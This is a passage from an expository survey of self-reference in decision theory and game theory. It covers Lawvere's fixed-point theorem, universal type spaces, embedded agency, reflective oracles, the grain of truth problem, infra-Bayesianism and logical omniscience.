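The proof also suggests a repair, which is to limit how sharply responses can vary from one agent to another. For instance, we could require that responses to two agents never differ by more than the distance between the agents. The policies within the limit then form a compact collection. The Cantor set, the space of all infinite sequences of zeros and ones, maps continuously onto every non-empty compact space with distances, so agents described by infinite bit strings can between them have every policy within the limit. However, an agent's response to itself may vary more sharply than the limit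 allows, so policies that depend on such responses may be missing. As the ten-bit example suggests, telling the agents apart accurately enough may also require very long descriptions.

### A disputed general answer

Armstrong's theorem leaves out many infinite-dimensional spaces. In *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, McCallum (2020) gives a negative answer for every topological space, the most general kind of space with a notion of closeness, as long as the policies also have a suitable topology.

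McCallum's one-paragraph proof relies on Lawvere's argument being constructive. Given the map f and a function t, Lawvere's argument constructs a fixed point of t. Suppose a suitable space X existed. McCallum moves to a restricted mathematical universe that contains a version of X and f but relatively few other sets. In this universe, according to the proof, some continuous function from [0,1] to itself has no fixed point, although Lawvere's argument would produce one.

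That last step appears to be wrong. Logicians can construct such functions for a square, but not for an interval. If some fraction is a fixed point, it belongs to the restricted universe, since every fraction does. Otherwise, the function moves each fraction up or down, and calculating its value accurately enough shows which. We can then halve the interval repeatedly, always keeping a half whose left end moves up and whose right end moves down, which closes in on a fixed point. McCallum cites a proof that Brouwer's theorem implies weak König's lemma, which says that every infinite tree of binary strings has an infinite path. That implication requires at least two dimensions, and *Constructive equivalence between Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and weak König's lemma* (2026) also derives the lemma from the two-dimensional case.

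Alex Mennen corrected a side remark about computational complexity, but not the main theorem, in the discussion of *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, McCallum's post about the preprint. Higuchi cites the theorem without reproducing its proof. The general problem is still open unless someone repairs the step about the interval.

McCallum also offers a positive result that uses two notions of closeness, a finer one for agents as they choose and a coarser one for agents as others observe them. The result is easy to get if Lawvere's proof doesn't also have to work. If no two agents count as close when they choose, every map from agents to policies is continuous, so we only need as many agents as policies. To make Lawvere's proof work too, McCallum requires that anything that varies continuously with an agent and its policy also varies continuously with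 the agent in the coarser sense. The distance between an agent's policy and a fixed policy is one such thing, so f itself would have to be continuous in the coarser sense. But McCallum's agents form a compact space in that sense, so Armstrong's argument rules out such an f, and the condition seems impossible to meet.

### Agents that may never answer

Around 1970 the logician Dana Scott found spaces that each contain a member for every continuous function from the space to itself, under an unusual definition of continuity. Higuchi uses one of the simplest, the space of all sets of whole numbers, as an example.

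We can think of a set of whole numbers as everything a program ever prints. The program may print the numbers in any order but can't retract any. A function from these sets to these sets is continuous in Scott's sense if each number in the output depends on only finitely many numbers in the input and stays there when the input grows. We can write such a function as a list of rules like "once 3 and 7 have appeared, print 12". There are as many possible rules as whole numbers, so we can number the rules. Each list of rules then becomes a set of whole numbers, and the function becomes a member of the space it acts on.

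If agents print 0 to cooperate and 1 to defect, then some agent does the opposite of what each agent it meets does to itself. When it meets itself, it waits for its own answer and prints nothing, so its set of outputs is empty. Swapping 0 and 1 leaves the empty set unchanged, so the empty set is the fixed point that Lawvere's theorem requires. Replacing each set with its complement would still cause a contradiction, but that function isn't continuous, because its output shrinks as its input grows.

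A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested solving the original problem with one of Scott's spaces. This would work if the space contained a copy of [0,1] and had a continuous map onto that copy that left each of the copy's points fixed. No such map exists for the ordinary interval in a space like the one above. A program that has printed nothing so far could go on to print anything, so the response to the empty set has to approximate the response to every other set. One exact number approximates another only if the two are equal, so every policy is constant.

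The suggestion does work in suitable spaces if responses can be intervals, such as "between 0.2 and 0.6", that narrow as more information arrives. The agent that responds with 1 − p can then meet itself without difficulty, but its response may remain "between 0 and 1" forever. Scott's spaces therefore include every policy by allowing some agents to never settle on an exact response.

### A universe in which the whole numbers are enough

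Another solution is to change the logic. Bauer and Hanson (2026), in *The Countable Reals*, construct a topos, a mathematical universe with its own internal logic, in which all sequences of numbers in [0,1] can be put in a list indexed by the whole numbers. Agents in this universe can be whole numbers. Agent m responds to agent n with the nth term of the mth sequence, so every policy belongs to some agent.

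The construction starts with a sequence of numbers in [0,1] discovered by the logician Joseph Miller. Its definition uses a numbered list of programs that can look up the binary digits of the terms in any such sequence. Some numbers have two binary expansions (one half is both 0.1000… and 0.0111…), so a program counts as computing a number from a sequence only if it gets the same result whichever expansions we use for the terms. In a Miller sequence μ, whenever program n computes a number in [0,1] from μ, that number is the nth term, μ(n).

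A program can refer to its own number, but two simple attempts to use this to break the rule fail. If program n computes 1 − μ(n), then μ(n) has to be one half, which is no contradiction. Suppose program n instead looks at the first binary digit of μ(n) and outputs the other digit. If μ(n) is one half, its first digit can be 0 or 1, depending on the expansion. The program then doesn't count as computing anything, so μ(n) doesn't have to match its output.

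The proof that Miller sequences exist starts with an arbitrary sequence a. Each program gets the smallest interval containing every number that its output could turn out to be, over all the ways of writing a. The interval is a single point if the program computes a number from a. A relative of Brouwer's theorem for functions whose values are sets then guarantees a sequence μ whose nth term lies in the nth interval for μ itself, for every n. Bauer and Hanson find it either ironic or fascinating that such classical theorems help build a universe with a different logic.

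In that universe, a number exists only if some program computes it from μ, and by Miller's rule every such number in [0,1] is a term of μ. However, several familiar laws no longer hold there.

| Principle | In the new universe |
|---|---|
| Every statement is either true or false (excluded middle) | fails |
| Given a non-empty set for each whole number, some function chooses a member of each (countable choice) | fails |
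| Every infinite sequence of zeros and ones either contains a 1 or is all zeros | fails |
| Any two real numbers are either equal or not equal | fails |
| Every real number is either at most zero or at least zero | holds |
| A function on [0,1] that starts below zero and ends above it is zero somewhere | holds |

Cantor's proof that nobody can list all sequences of zeros and ones doesn't use any of the laws given up, so agents with two responses remain impossible. Agents that respond with points on a circle also remain impossible. Bauer and Hanson derive Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's in a few lines, which Garrabrant had hoped to do in ordinary mathematics.

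The stronger version of Garrabrant's problem has a positive answer there too. Bauer and Hanson's list gives agent m the policy that program m computes, if program m computes one. For any recipe in the universe that assigns a policy to each agent, there is a program that looks up the policy assigned to its own number and follows it, so the agent with that number has exactly the policy that the recipe assigns to it. In particular, the universe contains a FairBot.

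None of this conflicts with Armstrong's theorem. Viewed from ordinary mathematics, the universe contains only countably many policies, the ones programs can compute from μ. No function on the universe's real numbers has a jump, so it contains no policy of cooperating only with agents that cooperate with themselves with probability exactly one half. As in Scott's spaces, there is an agent for every policy partly because there are fewer policies than in ordinary mathematics.

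### Beliefs about beliefs

Game theorists faced a similar problem with beliefs. What a player should do may depend on her beliefs about the world, about the other player's beliefs, about his beliefs about her beliefs, and so on. In the 1960s John Harsanyi proposed summarizing this infinite hierarchy as the player's *type*. In a type space, each type comes with a probability measure over the basic facts and the other player's type. A probability measure assigns a probability to each event, and if two events can't occur together, the probability that one or the other occurs is the sum of their probabilities.

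Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that if the basic facts form a compact space S, some type space T includes every coherent hierarchy of beliefs. A one-to-one correspondence, continuous in both directions, links T to the space of all probability measures on pairs from S and T. Eisenstat showed that no space can have such a correspondence with its policies.

Probability measures are easier to fit in. For example, suppose the types are the points of the Cantor set, which we can think of as infinite sequences of coin tosses, with 1 for heads. We can specify any belief about such a sequence by giving the probability that the first toss is heads, then the probability that the second is heads after each possible first toss, and so on. This is a countable list of numbers in [0,1]. If we write each number in binary and interleave all the digits, we get one infinite sequence of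 zeros and ones, which is again a point of the Cantor set. So every probability measure on the Cantor set has a label in the Cantor set, and small changes in the label make only small changes in the measure.

The probability measures on any compact metric space form another compact metric space, so the Cantor set maps continuously onto them. Two measures are close if continuous functions have nearly the same averages under both. For example, if agents y₁, y₂, … converge to y, then certainty of facing yₙ converges to certainty of facing y. Policies, however, don't form a compact collection. Suppose that for each n we have a policy that responds to yₙ with 1 and to the other agents in the sequence with 0. Any two of these policies differ by 1 on some agent, so no finite number of them can approximate the rest.

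The diagonal argument is also weaker here, because a probability measure can't assign numbers to types independently of one another. Suppose there are three types and each gives probability 0 to meeting its own type. Reversing the diagonal produces a row that gives probability 1 to each of the three types. This row differs from every type's beliefs, but nobody could hold it as a belief because its probabilities add up to 3.

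### Knowledge and assumptions

A standard model describes what a player knows by the set of states she considers possible, and she knows whatever is true in all of them. In 1998 Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet proved that there is no universal space for knowledge when there are at least two players and some basic fact to be uncertain about. In a separate paper that year, they showed that a universal space for probabilistic beliefs does exist, even without assumptions about closeness.

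Hierarchies of knowledge and hierarchies of probabilistic belief differ after infinitely many levels. Suppose that for every n, Ann considers it possible that the first n tosses of a coin all land heads. This doesn't settle whether she considers an endless run of heads possible. But the probabilities she gives to the finite runs do settle the probability of the endless run, which must be their limit. In the same way, the finite levels of a hierarchy of probabilistic beliefs determine every level above them. With knowledge, two players can agree at every finite level and differ at the first infinite one. Heifetz and Samet showed that new differences can go on appearing through all the ordinals, so no set contains every possible type.

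Adam Brandenburger and Jerome Keisler found a contradiction that needs only a few levels of beliefs about beliefs. A player *assumes* something if the player believes it and all of the player's other beliefs follow from it. Suppose Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Does she believe that Bob's assumption is wrong? If she does, the assumption she attributes to Bob is right, so she shouldn't believe that it is wrong. If she doesn't, the assumption she attributes to him is wrong, and since she knows her own mind, she should believe that it is wrong.

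Let D be the set of Ann's types that believe Bob's assumption about her to be wrong. Suppose some type b of Bob assumes exactly D, and some type a of Ann considers only b possible. Then a belongs to D if and only if b's assumption is wrong about a, that is, if and only if a doesn't belong to D. This is a contradiction, so either no type of Bob assumes D or no type of Ann is certain that he is such a type. Brandenburger and Keisler (2006) proved that no model of two players' beliefs can be complete for first-order logic. In any model, some type of one player meets a condition that first-order logic can express but that no type of the other player assumes.

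This is a two-person version of Russell's paradox, although deriving it exactly takes some care. Higuchi reports that Samson Abramsky and Jonathan Zvesper derived it from a version of Lawvere's theorem for relations instead of functions. He adds that their version constrains how the operation on predicates behaves under substitution, so it doesn't apply to arbitrary operations on sets of types.

Restricting what players can assume avoids the contradiction. Suppose a player can assume only closed sets, which contain the limits of all their convergent sequences. The non-empty closed subsets of the Cantor set form a compact space, so we can list them using the points of the Cantor set. By the argument above, D can't be on that list. Bob can still assume many things about Ann, but not that she believes his assumption is wrong.

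### Types with preferences

Probability measures describe agents who satisfy something like Savage's axioms. More cautious agents, such as those who judge an act by the lowest of several expected values, have preferences that no single measure represents. In 1996 Larry Epstein and Tan Wang replaced each type's probability measure with a preference relation over acts whose outcomes may depend on the basic facts and on the other players' types. They proved that a universal space of such types exists if the preferences satisfy certain regularity conditions, including continuity.

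Alfredo Di Tillio (2008) assumed less. He required preferences to be transitive and, in a weaker sense, continuous, but not complete, so types may leave some acts unranked. Continuity here means that if an agent strictly prefers one act to another and a series of events shrinks to nothing, changing either act on a late enough event in the series doesn't reverse the preference. This condition plays roughly the same role for preferences as the rule about limits does for probabilities, and it lets the finite levels of the hierarchy determine the rest. Ganguli, Heifetz and Lee's theorem on preference types also covers some discontinuous preferences, and its proof extends Heifetz and Samet's method for probabilities.

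These results don't contradict the counting argument, which shows that an infinite domain has more orderings than members. Most orderings of acts violate the continuity conditions, and the universal spaces contain no types for them.

The types also have no preferences about which types there are. Acts have outcomes such as payoffs, and other players' types matter only as something to be uncertain about. An agent with preferences over everything would presumably care what other agents are like. Suppose we give each type a utility function over all types, which can be any continuous function with values in [0,1]. If the types form an infinite compact metric space, Armstrong's argument applies again, with utilities in place of responses. No continuous assignment of utility functions to types can include every such function, though one can include all those that stay within a fixed limit on how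 sharply they change.

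## World-models that include the agent

Game theorists describe a type space from outside, so its size doesn't matter. An agent that has to act needs a model of the world that it can store and use, and if the agent is part of the world, the model has to include the agent too. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difficulty with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means she lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and may have to predict other agents who are predicting her. Savage's agent, who ranks functions from states to outcomes, is in Alexei's position.

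### Why a complete model doesn't fit

Suppose a world consists of 100 bits, 10 of which are an agent's memory. The world has 2^100 possible states and the memory has 1,024, so the memory can't be in a different state for each state of the world. Recording its own 10 bits exactly would already fill it. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) proves a general version of this for a program running inside a larger computational world. The program's capacity can't exceed the number of its internal states.

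This is only a limit on detail. A program can contain a full description of its own code, so self-reference alone is no obstacle. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent might know the exact laws of physics and starting conditions but be unable to work out most of what follows from them. An infinite agent can be as large as the world that contains it, just as there are as many even numbers as whole numbers.

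An agent that is certain what it will choose faces a different problem. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is certain that it will take the $10. The probability that it takes the $5 is then zero, and the expected value of taking the $5, calculated in the usual way from conditional probabilities, is undefined because the calculation divides zero by zero.

Agents that rely on proofs can do even worse. Demski and Garrabrant describe one that takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that taking the $5 is better. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

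1. If P has a proof, an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes the $5.
2. P is then true. The agent does get $5, and the other half of P holds because its "if" clause is false.
3. The agent's own logic can verify steps 1 and 2, so it can prove that if P has a proof, P is true.
4. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement. So P has a proof, and the agent takes the $5.

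This agent's mistake is in its model of what would happen if it acted differently, not in its preferences, which rank $10 above $5.

### Putnam's contrarian sequence

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument to show that no computable method of prediction can learn every computable pattern. Suppose a predictor sees a sequence of bits one at a time and calculates the probability that the next bit is 1. We can construct a sequence in which the next bit is 0 whenever the predictor gives 1 a probability of at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Anyone who can run the predictor can also generate this sequence, yet the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half.

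For example, Laplace's rule of succession assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being 1 after n bits, k of which were 1.

| Bits so far | Probability of 1 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The contrarian sequence is 010101…, one of the simplest patterns there is, and Laplace's rule never catches on. (Some predictors produce probabilities that a program can only approximate, so it can't always tell whether one is exactly one half. An approximation to within 0.1 is enough, and the predictor then never gives the actual bit more than 0.6.)

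We could add 010101… to the predictor's hypotheses, but the improved predictor would have a new contrarian sequence. A computable predictor also can't consider all computable hypotheses at once. Suppose a program could list every computable probability distribution over sequences. Giving the kth distribution a weight of 1/2^k would produce a computable predictor, which would give the first n bits of its contrarian sequence a probability of at most 0.6^n. But the distribution that is certain of this sequence would also be on the list, with some fixed weight w, so the predictor would give those n bits a probability of at least w. For large n, 0.6^n is less than w, which is a contradiction, so no such program exists.

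In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff found a way around this by admitting more hypotheses. His class includes distributions that a program can only approximate from below, and ones that lose some probability because the program generating the bits may stop. A program can list these distributions, and a mixture of them that favours hypotheses with short descriptions also belongs to the class. But predicting with the mixture requires dividing one such approximation by another. The result is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to it but can't determine how close they are. Solomonoff's predictor learns every computable sequence, but its own contrarian sequence isn't computable.

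An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle, such as whether a given program ever halts. Giving programs an ordinary oracle recreates the problem for a larger class of programs. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that the best predictor for this larger class is not computable even with that oracle, and that this is true of every oracle whose answers are deterministic.

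### The grain of truth problem

A Bayesian predicts well in the long run if the truth is among their hypotheses. If they give the true hypothesis a prior weight of 1/1,024, then, measured by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, their predictions never fall more than 10 bits behind those of someone who knew the truth, however long the sequence. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer applied this idea to repeated games in which each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give some weight to what the others will actually do. They proved that if each player also responds optimally to those beliefs, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.

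Such beliefs are hard to find because what the others do depends on what they believe. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) state the problem as finding a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about which of its strategies the others are using.

It is easy to find a small class of strategies that contains the best response to any beliefs about which of them an opponent uses. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class consists of the strategies that cooperate up to some round and defect from then on, but defect forever as soon as anyone else defects. A player who believes that the opponent uses one of these will defect forever after the first defection, because the opponent will too. The player's only other decision is when to defect first, and every choice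 gives a strategy in the class. But the class leaves out even the strategy of copying the opponent's last move.

The class of all strategies contains every best response, but it is uncountable, and a prior can give positive weight to only countably many hypotheses. The class of computable strategies is countable, but the best response to a mixture of them need not be computable. The same problem affects AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, which combines Solomonoff's predictor with perfect planning. AIXI's hypotheses are environments that a program can approximate from below. AIXI itself can't be approximated that way, so its hypotheses don't include a world that contains a second AIXI.

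*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why we can't just add the missing strategy. If Ann's strategy is missing from Bob's hypotheses, adding it changes Bob's beliefs and therefore his best response. His new strategy may be missing from Ann's hypotheses, and adding it there may change what she does, and so on. The class of hypotheses has to contain the best responses to itself from the start.

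Demski and Garrabrant compare this to mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else. No map that shows a single route can be right. But if there are only two possible routes and the map gives each a probability of one half, the builders can't prove it wrong by choosing the less likely route, because neither is less likely. If they choose by tossing a coin, the map's probabilities are exactly right.

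### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) turns this idea into a general construction. Given a machine M and a fraction p, the oracle answers whether the probability that M outputs 1 is greater than p. M may toss coins and consult the same oracle. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any chance of a yes.

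Suppose a machine checks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if it is and 1 if it isn't.

- If its probability of outputting 1 were above one half, the oracle would always answer yes, and the machine would never output 1.
- If the probability were below one half, the oracle would always answer no, and the machine would always output 1.
- So the probability is exactly one half. The oracle then has to answer yes half the time, which the rules allow.

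The oracle sometimes tosses a biased coin. If the machine queries a threshold of 0.7 instead, the same reasoning shows that it outputs 1 with probability 0.7, so the oracle answers yes 30% of the time. The contradiction never arises because no machine can determine for certain that a probability is exactly at the threshold, although it can estimate any such probability to arbitrary precision by querying one threshold after another.

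It isn't obvious that one oracle can satisfy all these conditions, since its answers affect the machines it answers questions about. In the first example, the machine's output jumps from 1 to 0 as the probability in its query passes one half. Like the rule "cooperate if p is below one half and otherwise defect", this function has no fixed point. Allowing any answer at the threshold fills in the jump with a vertical line, which crosses the diagonal and so gives a fixed point. A theorem of Shizuo Kakutani gives conditions under which functions whose values are sets have fixed points, and Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of it.

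1. Start with a guess about how likely the oracle is to answer yes to each question, and how likely each machine is to output 1.
2. Revise the guesses about the oracle. The chance of a yes becomes 1 if the guess for the machine is above the threshold, 0 if it is below, and anything at all if the two are equal.
3. Revise the guesses about the machines by looking one step ahead. A machine that is about to toss a coin gets the average of the guesses for the two situations it could end up in. A machine that is about to consult the oracle gets an average weighted by the guessed chance of each answer.
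4. For any starting guess, the permitted revisions form a non-empty convex set, meaning that any average of two permitted revisions is also permitted. Limits of permitted revisions are permitted too. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees a guess that is one of its own permitted revisions.
5. An oracle that answers according to this guess is reflective.

This is the same kind of theorem that guarantees Miller sequences. When a machine may run forever, the oracle has some freedom in the probabilities it assigns to the machine's outputs. If a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle can assign any probability from 0.3 to 0.8 to the output 1.

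Agents can use these questions to choose actions. In matching pennies, the player who wins if the coins match asks whether the opponent's probability of showing heads is more than half, and shows heads if so. The opponent asks whether the first player's probability of showing tails is more than half, and also shows heads if so. If either player favoured one side, the other would always exploit it, and the player who favoured that side would then switch. The only consistent answers make both players show heads half the time, which is the game's Nash equilibrium. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle always leads such agents to a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium has some reflective oracle that leads them to it.

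### A class that contains its own best responses

In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used reflective oracles to address the grain of truth problem. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, say the 2016 paper didn't state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem quite correctly, and they supply one. They fix a single reflective oracle and consider every strategy that a machine with access to it can follow. This class of strategies has three properties that the class of computable strategies lacks.

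- A program can list it. The oracle assigns any probability that a machine loses by running forever, so every machine on the list yields a complete strategy.
- It contains a strategy that gives every other strategy in the class at least its prior weight. The machine for this strategy consults the oracle about its own predictions.
- It contains the best responses. A machine with the oracle can estimate how good each action is, but it can't tell whether two actions are equally good. It therefore asks the oracle which is better, and if they are tied, a random answer does no harm.

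In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with beliefs spread over this class eventually play much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. If the players don't know the game, or even that other players exist, Wyeth and colleagues have them explore more. Each player occasionally picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best strategy for that hypothesis. The probability that each player's strategy is close to a best response then tends to 1.

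The class contains every strategy that a program can calculate to any desired precision. For a suitable choice of oracle, all its strategies are limit-computable. The class is much larger than any previously known to solve the problem, but it leaves out some strategies, and Putnam's argument shows which.

Kusum studies a version of Solomonoff's predictor that belongs to the corresponding class of hypotheses about bits. Suppose a machine uses the oracle to check whether the predictor's probability for 1 is greater than one half, then outputs the bit the predictor gives the lower probability. This machine is one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the predictor's probabilities must approach the machine's actual ones. But whenever the predictor gives one bit a higher probability, the machine is certain to output the other, and the predictor is off by more than one half. So from some point on,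 the predictor must give both bits a probability of exactly one half, and the machine's behaviour approaches that of a fair coin.

Someone outside the class could break the ties by always choosing 0 when the predictor assigns each bit a probability of exactly one half. The predictor would never learn the resulting sequence, so no machine with the oracle can generate it with certainty. But Kusum also proves that the predictor's average error tends to zero on any sequence, even if we count only the predictions in some range, as long as that range contains infinitely many. So the predictor can't keep giving the wrong bit a probability of 0.6 or more forever. Its predictions for the contrarian sequence tend to one half, as they would for coin tosses.

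The diagonal argument still applies to deterministic strategies. John Nachbar proved that in many repeated games, no class of strategies can meet four reasonable-looking conditions at once. One condition requires, roughly, that for every strategy that randomizes, the class has a deterministic strategy that takes only actions the randomizing one might take. The class of Wyeth and colleagues doesn't meet this condition. It contains a contrarian strategy that, in round t, checks which of two actions the tth machine on the list is more likely to take, and then takes the other. In the round with its own number, it picks either action with equal probability. Every deterministic strategy in the class belongs to some machine on the list, and in the round with that machine's number, it takes an action that the contrarian strategy would not take.

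The choice of oracle also matters. There are almost no limits on how an oracle can treat a machine that never stops, so every probability distribution belongs to the class of some reflective oracle. But each oracle's class is countable, so none contains them all. The players also have to share one oracle, which in effect selects an equilibrium for them. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, though they suggest it might make sense for people who share a culture. This seems to be the solution's weakest point, because the grain of truth problem was about how separate agents could come to understand one another. Demski and Garrabrant object that the agents also need unlimited computing power, so these agents are still very different from Emmy.

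### In what sense this answers Garrabrant's problem

Garrabrant (2017), in *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem*, remarks that reflective oracles already provide a FairBot, an agent that treats everyone exactly as they treat it. FairBot can refer to its own code, so it can query the oracle to narrow down the probability that another agent will cooperate with it, then cooperate with that same probability. When it meets a copy of itself, any probability is consistent, and the oracle determines which one holds.

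More generally, as in Bauer and Hanson's universe, for any computable recipe that assigns each machine a program to follow, some machine already behaves as its assigned program would. Garrabrant asked for this property, but for a different collection of policies. Here the agents are countable, and the policies are those that a machine with the oracle can carry out, instead of all continuous functions on a space. Where a policy would have to jump, the oracle can take a value in between. Garrabrant thinks that reflective oracles may offer every benefit he wanted except simplicity. They don't provide the space that his problem requires.

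### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI and the Bayesian players of Wyeth and colleagues treat their own decisions as separate from the environment they are learning about. For the agents of Meulemans and colleagues, each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, so these agents predict their own actions as well as their observations.

This can change what they do. Suppose such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. It expects the copy to do whatever it does, so it cooperates. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. The calculation also requires the agent to give every action a positive probability, which prevents the division by zero in the case of the two bills. The agent can ensure this by including a universe where everything happens at random among those it considers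 possible.

To solve the grain of truth problem for these agents, Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles and also propose an alternative. Their new oracle answers questions only about the next bit, as predicted by a mixture over all universes whose programs may consult that same oracle. With this oracle, programs that never halt no longer contribute arbitrary amounts to the predictions. But all agents must share the same prior, and each program must set a limit on its questions before asking any, so agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

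The new class contains every computable universe, along with universes that combine a computable environment with agents of this kind. Meulemans and colleagues count any uncomputable universe in the class as a drawback unless they need it to accommodate the agents.

### Hypotheses that leave things out

Another approach is to allow incomplete hypotheses. Vanessa Kosoy models an incomplete hypothesis as a convex set of probability distributions, which contains every distribution consistent with the hypothesis. For example, the hypothesis "every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it" doesn't constrain the odd-numbered bits. An agent like Emmy could use such a hypothesis to describe the parts of the world it understands without modeling the larger agents that control the rest.

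Kusum reports a proof by Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane that Solomonoff's original predictor, an ordinary Bayesian, sometimes fails to learn even this simple rule. They choose the odd bits based on the predictor's own probabilities, so the sequence as a whole isn't computable. The predictor then infinitely often gives the correct even bit a probability well below 1.

The reflective version of the predictor does learn such rules. Suppose a rule sets computable upper and lower limits on the probability of each next bit. Kusum compares the predictor with a hypothesis that copies its predictions but moves any that break the limits to the nearest permitted value. A machine with the oracle can compute this amended hypothesis, so it is in the predictor's class, and the predictor's total log loss can exceed the hypothesis's by at most a fixed number of bits. If the rule is true,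 every large violation adds to the predictor's expected log loss relative to the hypothesis, so there can't be many. If the fixed number is 100, for instance, the expected number of predictions that miss the limits by more than 0.1 is below 3,500, however long the sequence.

In 2020, Kosoy and a co-author writing as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of choice based on incomplete hypotheses. In the simplest case, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each policy by its lowest expected utility under any of them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applied the theory to agents that learn from rewards.

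An agent that ranks options by their worst-case expected utility can violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Suppose the agent knows nothing about the next odd bit, and its utility equals the number of dollars it wins. It values a bet that pays $100 if the bit is 1 at $0, because the bet could pay nothing. It values a bet that pays $100 if the bit is 0 at $0 for the same reason. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to decide which bet to take, its expected winnings are $50 whatever the bit is. The agent is therefore indifferent between the two bets but strictly prefers a mixture of them to either one, which independence forbids.

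Incomplete hypotheses also don't let an agent learn every rule. Kosoy proved that for any countable family of incomplete hypotheses that meets certain conditions, some predictor learns to follow whichever of them are true. But each way of fixing the even bits is a different rule, and there are uncountably many ways to fix them. For any predictor, some sequence of even bits always goes against its predictions. An agent can ensure that one of its hypotheses is true by including "anything might happen", which holds in every world, but under that hypothesis a policy is worth only as much as its worst possible outcome.

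## Preferences and uncertainty about mathematics

An agent can have a complete description of something and still not know what follows from it. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, imagines offering someone either $100 or a box. The box is empty if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and contains $200 otherwise. Suppose the digit isn't 1. Most people don't know this, so the box is a gamble to them, and some would rather have the $100.

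Savage's theory can't describe their situation. A state is a complete and consistent way things might be, so the square root of 2 has the same digits in every state. The box therefore contains $200 in every state, and taking it is the same act as receiving $200 for certain.

Probability theory has the same consequence, known as logical omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2. A statement can't be more probable than what it implies, so an ideal reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Savage knew about the problem, and in 1967 he asked whether one could improve the theory or whether that would "entail paradox, as I am inclined to believe but am unable to demonstrate".

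Computers can't be logically omniscient either. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove that no program can calculate coherent probabilities for all sentences of arithmetic while giving every theorem probability 1.

1. Suppose a program could. Go through the sentences in order, adding either the sentence or its negation to a growing collection, so that the collection as a whole keeps a probability above zero. At least one choice always works, and a precise enough calculation will find it.
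2. The finished collection settles every sentence. It is also consistent with the axioms, because anything they refute has probability zero.
3. So a program can generate a complete and consistent extension of the axioms of arithmetic, which Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out.

Limit-computable probabilities of this kind exist, but Mercier and colleagues consider them useless in practice because nobody can tell how close a given approximation is.

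### Impossible worlds

The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka argued in 1975 that if we model knowledge with worlds, either the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, or some of the worlds it considers are impossible. In the formal models of *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, an impossible world has a list of the sentences that count as true there, and the list can be inconsistent. For Lipman's box, we need nine impossible worlds, one for each wrong digit. If the agent considers all ten digits equally likely, the box is worth $180 on average.

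Lipman sees three problems with simply adding such worlds to Savage's theory. First, the agent has to rank many more acts. With two possible prizes, one state allows two acts, while ten states allow 1,024, so a theory of limited reasoners would require more of them than the original did. Second, some of the worlds are very strange. If someone fails to notice that 200 × 1 is 200, there must be a world where it isn't. Third, Savage's theory requires sensible preferences given any event, but nobody has sensible preferences among three envelopes on learning that the first contains $10 more than the second, the second $10 more than the third, and the third $10 more than the first.

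Lipman therefore starts with the agent's preferences over ordinary acts on possible states, given various pieces of consistent information, and works out which impossible worlds the agent must have in mind. If it prefers $100 to the box, it must think the box could be empty. Piermont (2021) similarly shows how to identify, from someone's choices, which implications they fail to perceive. On Lipman's approach, impossible worlds, like utilities, help to describe the agent's preferences, but the agent doesn't have to rank them.

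An agent with preferences over absolutely everything might have to rank impossible worlds too. Their number is no obstacle, because if each is described by a list of sentences in a language with countably many sentences, there are no more of them than there are real numbers, and they form a set. It is less clear what would make one impossible world better than another, for example if 7 is even in one and it both rains and doesn't rain in the other.

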